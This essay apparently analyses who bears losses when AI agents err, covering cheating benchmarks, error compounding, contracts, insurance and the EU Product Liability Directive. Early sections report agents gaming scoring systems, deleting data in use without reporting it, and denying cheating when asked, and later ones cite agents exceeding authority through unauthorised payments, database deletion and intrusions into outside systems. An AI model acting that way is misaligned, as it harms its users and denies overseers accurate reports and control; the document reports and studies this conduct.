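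In December 2026, Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated when working as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating included tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

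OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also reports that the seven models that cheated least were all made by OpenAI and Anthropic, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the model, and a deployer who ignored published results like these would find it harder to show reasonable care.

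The lowest figure, 0.8%, is an average across 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others would get the same score, but a company whose work resembles that scenario would face the 20% rate. Gray Swan's scenarios also give agents opportunities to cheat, which many ordinary tasks don't.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Rate | Comparison with people |
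|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, 2025 | Code with a known type of security flaw | 45% of samples | None |
| METR, 2026 | Code that passes automated tests but that a maintainer would reject | About half | Adjusted for rejected human work |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | Cheating, on average over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | None |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked. An agent's report that it has finished a job properly is therefore weak evidence. To compare this behaviour with that of humans, researchers would have to put employees through the same scenarios with the same temptations.

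### How small errors compound

Small error rates add up over a long task, as they do over a long conversation with a chatbot. If an agent takes 50 independent steps that are each 99% reliable, its chance of finishing without an error is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so about 39% of such tasks contain at least one error. To bring the figure for the whole task up to 95%, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

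Checking the work is often easier than making the agent that reliable. Suppose the agent performs each step correctly with probability s, a check after every step catches a share d of the errors, and the agent repeats a step until the check finds nothing wrong. The chance that an error survives a step is then

e = (1 − s)(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − s)d)

For s = 0.99 and d = 0.9, e is about 0.1%, a tenth of the original error rate.

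| Steps | No check | Check catches 50% of errors | Check catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

*Share of tasks finished without an error, if each step is 99% reliable.*

A single check at the end can work nearly as well. If it catches 90% of faulty results and the agent starts again each time it catches one, about 94% of the accepted 50-step results will be correct. But the agent will perform about 78 steps on average instead of 50, and the check comes too late if one of those steps deleted a database or sent a payment.

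In practice, errors are seldom independent. Syed and colleagues list a failure in which an agent deletes files because their names match the word "old", even though the files are still in use. If the agent has misunderstood the instruction, it will probably repeat the mistake when it tries again, and it may approve the faulty result when it checks its own work. Lemkin's agent was wrong about both the deletion and the remedy. A person, a conventional program or a different model is more likely to catch such an error, although two models can miss the same things.

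People who keep approving an AI agent's harmless actions may stop reading the requests, which Syed and colleagues call approval fatigue. False alarms add to these requests. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and a check wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, a 50-step task will produce an average of about 2.5 false alarms and 0.5 errors. It is better to ask for approval only before actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

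Backups and limits on what an agent may do reduce the damage from each error without changing how often errors occur. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) describes how the German investment firm Scalable Capital let customers trade through chatbots in August 2026. The chatbots could still recommend poor investments, but customers had to approve each trade, and the chatbots could not make payments or withdraw money.

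### What contracts do with the loss

When an AI agent causes a purely financial loss, the customer's first claim is usually under a contract that the supplier wrote. These contracts limit the supplier's liability.

Companies use disclaimers to exclude promises about quality. In a typical example, JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* offer the bank's website "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or fit for any particular purpose. If an agent's developer uses the same wording, a customer can't easily argue that the contract implied a maximum error rate.

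A liability cap sets the most that the supplier will pay, often the customer's fees from the previous 12 months. If a small business pays $25 a month for a coding agent that destroys data costing $50,000 to rebuild, it could recover at most $300 under a 12-month cap. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, which may be the largest part of the damage.

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, and a company may give one to its users or require one from them. Several AI developers promise to defend business customers against claims that an output infringes copyright, but they rarely offer the same protection if the output is wrong. Under JPMorgan's website terms, anyone who uses the bank's systems to reach data about other people's accounts must cover the bank's resulting losses, including those from a data breach. That wording could apply to a company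 whose AI agent logs in for its customers.

One reasonable argument for such limits is that a developer charging $25 a month can't know whether a customer will use its agent for a hobby or to run a payroll, and without a cap it would have to charge hobbyists for the risk of payroll errors. Large customers can negotiate and pay for a higher cap, but small businesses and consumers usually can't, and they also know the least about the error rate. American courts generally enforce these limits between businesses, although many won't do so if the supplier was grossly negligent. The EU's new liability law overrides the limits for some kinds of harm. A contract also can't bind someone who isn't a party to it, such as Services Australia.

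### JPMorgan's rule for outside agents

An agent that handles money involves at least the customer, the agent's developer and the bank. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), if customers let an agent use their login details, the bank will treat the agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally". Customers are responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. They must monitor it themselves, because the bank does not promise to check whether the agent's transactions make sense.

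The bank would prefer to keep most of these agents out. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of the risk from "rogue agents". A spokesperson told Hong that the bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved intermediaries. The contract therefore deals mainly with agents that get past the block.

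The bank can fairly argue that it did not choose the agent, can't see what the customer asked for, and receives what looks like a valid instruction. If it had to refund every mistake, its other customers would pay for errors in software the bank had never tested.

JPMorgan's rule for agents has a precedent in federal law, which limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they promptly report the loss of a card or password. Under the official interpretation, however, a consumer who gives a relative the card and password is fully liable, even if the relative takes more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative is no longer authorised. JPMorgan treats an agent like that relative. It is uncertain whether the law does too, because the interpretation refers to a "person". If software doesn't count as one, customers might keep some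 protection, since a contract cannot waive their rights under the statute.

The comparison with a relative also fails in practice. Customers can judge a relative's honesty and sue the relative afterwards, but they can't measure an agent's error rate, and the developer may have capped its liability at a few months' fees. The developer is best placed to reduce errors, but the two contracts together leave most of the loss with the customer. The problem will grow if consumers use agents to shop and pay for a wide range of goods and services, as the Consumer Bankers Association expects in *Agentic AI Payments*. The EU's new law will not help customers recover lost money either, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

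### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

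Yao would decide such cases by reading the log of the interaction to find where the agent left the task its user had authorised. Arranging access was part of the task, but committing the user to a large payment arguably was not. For agents that abandon their task entirely, Yao borrows a rule from employment law, under which an employer usually pays for harm an employee does at work, but not for harm done on a private errand. Likewise, the user would not pay for harm the agent did after abandoning its task, and the developer might be strictly liable for a defective product.

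JPMorgan's agreement has the opposite effect, because it makes the customer responsible when the agent exceeds its authority. The two rules cover different disputes, since the bank is an innocent third party and the developer is not. A court could hold the customer to the transfer and still let the customer recover from the developer. Yao's analogy is weaker where the user gave the agent very broad powers. An employee runs a private errand for personal reasons, whereas an AI agent usually strays because of a vague instruction, a design fault or both. The log may show the cause, but the developer often controls the log.

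Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Replit, for example, could not avoid a claim in California by saying that its agent, not the company, decided to delete a database. The law also rules out the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, which a Canadian tribunal thought Air Canada was making.

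AB 316 removes a defense without creating a new right to sue. The injured person still needs a claim in negligence, product liability or contract. The defendant can still argue that it took care, that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that the claimant was partly to blame. *AI Product Liability* (K&L Gates, 2026) interprets the law as leaving causation disputes to depend on the facts of each case. Foreseeability will probably be the main dispute. A developer can seldom predict a particular mistake, but it knows that its agents make certain kinds of mistakes. After the Replit deletion, any developer could foresee that an agent might destroy live data.

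The statute also leaves open how to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer. If a company's AI agent pays the wrong supplier when paying invoices, neither the company nor the developer can blame the software alone, but each can still argue that the other was at fault.

The agents' intrusions into other organisations' systems have prompted harsher proposals in Congress. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties pushed in autumn 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, arguing that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The AI LEAD Act, the earlier bill that would treat AI systems as products, has also not become law.

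Civil liability fits the problem better than criminal liability. The main federal hacking law requires intentional access, so prosecutors would struggle with a breach that nobody at the company intended. Congress could create an offence of recklessly releasing an unsafe agent, but a company might then hesitate to look for past breaches or report them. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching its own records. A duty to report promptly, with a lighter penalty for companies that comply, would address the delay more directly.

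### Why insurers exclude AI

A business can insure against some of the losses it must bear under its contracts, but its existing policy may no longer cover them. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they might cover losses it caused. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover injury, property damage and some other harms, including defamation. A company whose policy has the broadest exclusion could be uninsured if its chatbot falsely accused a competitor of fraud.

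The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider "absolute" exclusion for professional and management liability policies. It excludes claims involving almost any use of AI, so an accountant might lose cover for an error that began with an AI-written spreadsheet. Each insurer decides whether to use such wording, so businesses need to check their renewal documents for it.

Insurers can manage frequent losses if the losses are independent. A fire in one restaurant barely changes the risk of fire in another, so an insurer that covers thousands of restaurants can predict its total yearly losses. But thousands of companies may use the same AI model, and a single bad update could harm all of them in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an agent's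 error that caused 10,000 losses at once. The bugs that degraded Claude in 2025 affected many customers at once, though the harm to each was small.

Insurers also lack a long record of claims to use in setting prices. This may improve with time, but a model can change more often than a policy is renewed.

### Insurance for poor performance

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance for the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays if an AI tool performs worse than the parties expected from an initial assessment. If the insurer found a chatbot to be 95% accurate and its accuracy later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for losses caused by the decline, but the original 5% error rate would not trigger a payment.

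A hypothetical policy shows how the calculation works. A company uses an agent to process 50,000 invoices a year. The policy guarantees an error rate of no more than 2% and values each error at $40, the average cost of finding and correcting it. At the end of the year, the observed rate is 5%. The payment is

50,000 × (5% − 2%) × $40 = 1,500 × $40 = $60,000

The agent made 2,500 errors, which cost $100,000 at the agreed value of $40 each. The company still pays $40,000 of this, because it bears the cost of the first 1,000 errors, like the excess on a car insurance policy. After those 1,000, it has less reason to catch errors.

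An insurance contract for an AI agent has to define an error precisely. If the agent enters the right amount under the wrong department, the company may call it an error and the insurer may not. Giving every error the same fixed value makes claims simpler but less accurate. If the value is $40 and the agent pays a fraudulent invoice for $500,000, that counts as one $40 error. The company would need separate cover for the rare, large losses it can least afford.

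The parties must also measure the error rate. Checking all 50,000 invoices would take much of the time the agent saves, so they might check a random sample of 400. If 20 are wrong, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.1%. The correct payment could be anywhere from roughly $17,000 to $103,000. A sample of 5,000 would narrow the uncertainty to about $12,000 either way.

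### What private certification adds

Before selling cover, an insurer needs to know how good the agent is. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To get a certificate, a company needs both an outside audit of its controls and tests of the agent, including attempts to make it misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, and testers repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

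This kind of certification goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, which covers only how a company manages its AI. Repeated tests also suit a product that changes after sale, though an update released the day after a test could go untested for three months. But the certificate doesn't state an error rate, and a buyer who processes invoices would need to know whether the tests included invoices.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, announced insurance for its voice agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate. An insurer that also certifies agents has a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay for their mistakes. American fire insurers supported product testing in the 1890s for the same reason, and their laboratory, now UL, still certifies electrical goods.

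An insurer has less incentive to test a product rigorously if it can limit its losses in other ways, such as a low limit on payments or a long list of exclusions. The companies that seek certification also pay for it and may prefer an easy test. A buyer can learn more from the policy than from the certificate, because an insurer that promises to pay whenever errors exceed 2% loses money if the product does worse than that.

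## The EU Product Liability Directive

A company can limit by contract what it owes its business customers and insure against some of the rest, but in the European Union it will soon be unable to limit by contract what it owes a person injured by its defective software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It keeps strict liability for defective products and expressly extends it to software, including AI.

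The directive requires the EU's 27 member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, while products that reached it earlier stay under the old rules. In May 2026, the EU corrected the published text, which originally had "after 9 December".

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the version the legislators approved, begins with 64 recitals. These introductory paragraphs help courts interpret the articles but are not legally binding on their own.

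### Software as a product

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, along with electricity and raw materials. Under the recitals, software is covered whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A free chatbot is also covered if its developer supplies it in the course of business. American courts are still deciding case by case whether software is a product.

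However, the recitals state that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the old law in *VI v. KRONE – Verlag* (2021). A newspaper column had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that this error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

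If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would rely on that case. The injured reader could reply that the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and that a fault in the model's training or filters produced the advice. The reader seems to have the better argument, because the recitals' examples are files that someone wrote in advance. No court has decided the question.

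### Which losses the directive covers

Only people, not companies, can claim, although an insurer that has paid an injured person may take over that person's claim. Article 6 covers death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. Four hypothetical cases show the limits.

| What happens | Covered? | Reason |
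|---|---|---|
| A chatbot user develops a depressive disorder, which a psychiatrist diagnoses | Yes | Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm |
| An AI photo organiser deletes a family's photographs | Yes | The family did not use the data for work |
| A coding agent deletes a firm's customer database | No | The firm is not a person, and it used the data for work |
| A saver loses €20,000 by following a chatbot's investment advice | No | The loss is purely financial |

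The chatbot user would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused the disorder. The condition must also affect the user's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment, so ordinary distress at a false or rude answer does not count. National laws may vary. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, notes that Lithuania's draft omitted the words "medically recognised".

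The family's compensation depends on whether the photographs can be recovered. If a free backup exists, the family has no material loss. If a specialist recovers the files for €600, the developer owes €600. If the photographs cannot be recovered, most of the loss is sentimental, and whether the family can be compensated for it depends on national law.

The directive would protect a freelance photographer less than the family because it excludes data used even partly for work. It excludes other property only if the owner uses it solely for work. If faulty software destroyed the photographer's only laptop, used for both work and personal purposes, the directive would cover the laptop but not files used for both. According to the recitals, covering such data could lead to too many lawsuits.

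The saver's claim under the Directive fails because the money was not lost through an injury or damage to property or data. Wages that a patient loses during a hospital stay are covered because they result from an injury. The firm and the saver must rely on national contract, consumer or negligence law, and the firm's contract may cap the supplier's liability.

The directive leaves purely financial loss to other law mainly because it concerns safety. If a product merely works badly, a contract between buyer and seller can set what was promised and at what price. Strict liability for financial loss would also be hard to limit or insure, since one flawed market forecast could cost thousands of savers money at once, and some of them might then default on debts to others.

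This reasoning is weaker for consumers, who can't negotiate the terms. An agent that sends €20,000 to the wrong account does its user as much harm as one that floods a kitchen. The user's other legal options depend on the country. French law fairly readily compensates financial harm caused by carelessness, while German law seldom does so outside a contract.

### When software is defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the particular user believed. They take into account the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, its ability to keep learning and any recall. The test resembles the American consumer-expectations test and does not require the injured person to propose a safer design.

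Under the Directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that AI makes mistakes would therefore protect a developer less than such a notice protected OpenAI in the *Walters* defamation case. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A company that offers a chatbot to teenagers could hardly escape liability by pointing to a rule in its terms against discussing self-harm.

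A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The developer of a learning system therefore can't defend itself by showing that nobody programmed the harmful act.

The directive sets no acceptable error rate. If a program misses 10% of tumours, a court must decide whether the public is entitled to expect better, perhaps by comparing the program with radiologists. A newer version that misses only 5% does not by itself make the older one defective. Once a court has found one product defective, it may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each. This could help users of a hosted model, because they all use the same version, though the developer could reply that the danger arose only in certain conversations.

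### Who has to pay

Suppose a woman in Hungary buys an insulin pump in January 2027. An American company made the pump, and a second company supplies the AI program that sets the dose. In March an update makes the pump deliver too much insulin, and she spends a week in hospital.

She can sue the pump's maker, the AI company or both. Each is liable to her for the whole loss, and whichever pays can then try to recover a share from the other. Because the pump's maker is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue the firm that stored and dispatched the pump. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, she can ask the shop that sold the pump to name one, or to name its own supplier. The shop becomes liable if it does neither within a month of her request.

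A company that puts its own name on someone else's product counts as the manufacturer, so a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries, according to ActuIA. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer, for example if it retrains a general chatbot to give medical advice and so creates a new hazard. A hospital that only uses the pump is not a manufacturer, so the woman would have to prove under national law that the hospital was careless.

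Under the directive, someone else's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. In the Florida crash case, Tesla owed only its own share of the victims' losses. Under the directive, it would owe them the full amount and could then claim against the driver. But the injured person's own fault can reduce the award, for example if the woman ignored an alarm.

Article 15 bars companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract and bars member states from capping it by law. A term limiting the woman's claim to the price of the pump would therefore have no effect. The companies can still agree on how to divide the cost between themselves.

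### Getting the evidence

The woman must prove her damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Hospital records show the damage. The defect is harder to prove because the companies hold the test results, the update history and other customers' complaints.

Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. A blood test and the pump's record of the dose should be enough. This will be a large change in countries where courts rarely order disclosure, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss's *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The defendants can also request evidence from her, such as a record of what she ate and any insulin she injected herself.

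The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it must be able to protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who can attend a hearing. It can also require a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Under the recitals, the evidence also includes documents that the company would have to create by compiling information. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allows orders to create such documents, while Finland's limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for disobeying them.

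### When a court presumes a defect or a cause

Even with this evidence, the woman may be unable to explain what went wrong inside the program. Article 10 therefore requires the court to presume the defect or the causal link in certain situations. The companies can rebut every presumption. The article does not list ways to do so, but the last column gives possible rebuttals for the insulin case.

| What the woman establishes | What the court presumes | How a company might rebut it |
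|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Independent tests showing that the update was safe |
| The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Proof that the breach had no effect on the dose |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm | Defect | Logs showing that the pump worked correctly |
| The pump was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | Proof that she had injected extra insulin |
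| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever she has shown to be likely | Test data, or another cause, making it unlikely |

The presumption of defectiveness stops a company from gaining by withholding evidence. Without the presumption, a manufacturer with damaging test results might prefer to risk a penalty for disobeying the court. The company can still win, but only by proving that the product was safe, which is difficult without disclosing its own records.

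The presumption about safety rules lets claimants use regulatory breaches to support a claim for compensation. Insulin pumps already have to meet the EU's medical device rules. For other high-risk AI systems, a claimant could cite a breach of the AI Act's requirements on accuracy or record-keeping, but those requirements have been postponed until December 2027 or later, so the presumption is less useful for now. The rule must also be mandatory and intended to prevent the harm that occurred, so failing to follow a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would not be enough.

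The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A pump that delivers ten times the set dose is similar. A chatbot's plausible but dangerous answer is harder to classify, and Jones Day points out that the directive does not define "obvious malfunction".

The presumption for complex cases matters most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty in proving a claim, and a claimant does not have to explain how the program works or why its design makes proof difficult. The claimant still has to show that the defect or causal link is likely, which is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national courts often require.

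Numbers can show the difference. Suppose that 2 in 100,000 users of the pump went to hospital with low blood sugar each month before the update, and 8 in 100,000 afterwards. Six of every eight cases are then additional, so if users are otherwise alike, the chance that the update caused a particular case is

(8 − 2) / 8 = 75%

The directive does not set a percentage for "likely". A 75% chance should meet any ordinary meaning of the word, but a court that required 90% would find it too low. If the rate had risen only from 2 to 3, the chance would be 33% and the presumption would not apply. The companies hold these figures, so whether she can use the presumption may depend on disclosure.

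Companies' lawyers worry that the presumptions will in practice force manufacturers to prove their products safe. Jones Day reports that Sweden interprets them as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof. The recitals state that the directive aims to avoid such a reversal, and under the complexity rule a claimant who can show only an injury and a suspicion will still lose. But national wording could weaken that protection. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which the directive may not allow.

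### Updates, missing updates and later learning

Under the Third Restatement in the United States, courts judge a product as it was when sold. Under the directive, they also consider the moment when the product left its manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. This rule suits hosted AI models because their manufacturers can keep updating them.

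A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service under the manufacturer's control. The maker of the insulin pump therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the pump worked perfectly until March. If the new rules had applied to GPT-4o and a user had suffered a covered injury, OpenAI could not have used the defence on the grounds that the model's flattery appeared in a later update.

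The defence also fails if the defect is the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a company that could have fixed a danger and did not is liable for the resulting harm. The recitals mainly discuss security vulnerabilities, but the article refers to safety in general, so it could also cover a product's known tendency to give dangerous advice. If the company supplies the update and the owner carelessly fails to install it, the court may reduce or refuse the owner's compensation.

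An update may modify a product so substantially that the law treats it as new. Where product safety rules set no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. The same applies if an AI system changes this much through continuous learning.

A product already on sale before 9 December 2026 comes under the new rules if it is substantially modified after that date, which could matter a great deal for chatbots. Jones Day suggests that any update may have this effect, but the recitals support this only for substantial ones. Developers therefore have some reason to describe their updates as foreseen. It is less clear how the start date applies to a customer who joins an older hosted service in 2027, because signing up does not put a new copy of the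 service on the market.

An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but a minor update does not.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

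Under the state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. For a hosted model, the defence takes into account knowledge that emerges while the developer still controls the model, so a weakness that was unknown at launch may become discoverable when a researcher publishes a new way to test for it.

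The state-of-the-art defence is stricter on developers than negligence because it depends on whether discovering the flaw was possible, not on what discovery would have cost. Under the Hand formula for negligence, a developer could argue that testing for a very rare flaw was too expensive. Developers know that language models invent facts, so they could hardly call such errors undiscoverable, but they might make that argument about an unusual interaction between two systems.

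Member states may withhold the defence. Finland has long done so and would continue to under its draft law. According to Jones Day, Sweden and Germany propose to keep it because it makes insurance prices more predictable and preserves incentives to innovate. But a manufacturer can spread the cost of an undiscoverable defect over all its customers, while an injured user can't. Germany makes an exception for genetically engineered products, and Hungary restricts the defence for medicines.

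The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model in a public repository is therefore not strictly liable if it injures somebody. But a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or requires personal data and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A business that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services is a harder case, because the release is free but serves a commercial purpose.

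### Which countries have changed their laws

At least five member states had adopted their laws by early December 2026. Reed Smith lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and Wolf Theiss adds Slovakia. The fifth is Germany, where parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) tells German consumers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

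| Latest reported position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Draft or bill, November 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania, Slovenia |
| Draft or bill, August 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden |
| First steps only, August 2026 | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress, August 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

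Some countries in the last three rows may have acted since August, but several states will miss the deadline. Austria, for example, did not finish consulting on its draft until 12 November and had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. In a country that misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person must rely on the old national law, which judges have to interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. The person may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Bulgaria's draft would avoid part of this problem by applying to products marketed after 8 December even if parliament adopts it later.

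### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission originally planned a second law for claims that strict product liability does not cover. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have applied when someone sued a developer or deployer for carelessness under national law. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, it would also have allowed courts, in some circumstances, to presume that the breach led to the AI's harmful output.

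The proposal would have made existing rights to compensation easier to use, without creating new ones. Both companies and consumers could have relied on it, including for discrimination or financial loss where national law covered those harms. The firm with the deleted database and the saver with the bad advice might both have benefited. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

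On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president were divided. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable and nobody calls the charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some not yet in force, and objected to calls for more.

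Neither argument addresses the gap left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. The new Product Liability Directive already covers injuries caused by a defective AI product, just as it covers those caused by a faulty charger. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation.

Van Sparrentak's more specific proposal, an act that also covers testing and development, would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive. The Directive does not make a manufacturer liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. It would probably not cover an internal agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and a government agency could not claim under it in any case. Stanciuc adds that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework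 for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Another reason for new rules is that responsibility is hard to divide among the companies that build and use an AI system. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discusses this problem in an interview with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The Product Liability Directive makes several manufacturers liable for one defect but does little about a careless deployer, such as a bank that chose an unsuitable AI agent.

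Opponents could make a better case for waiting than Kokalari did. No court has yet applied the new presumptions, and a second set for negligence claims might repeat any mistakes in the first. That is a reason to delay copying the presumptions. But lawmakers will learn little from judgments under the Product Liability Directive about claims it excludes, so they would not need to wait for those judgments before passing a short law on testing and careless deployers.
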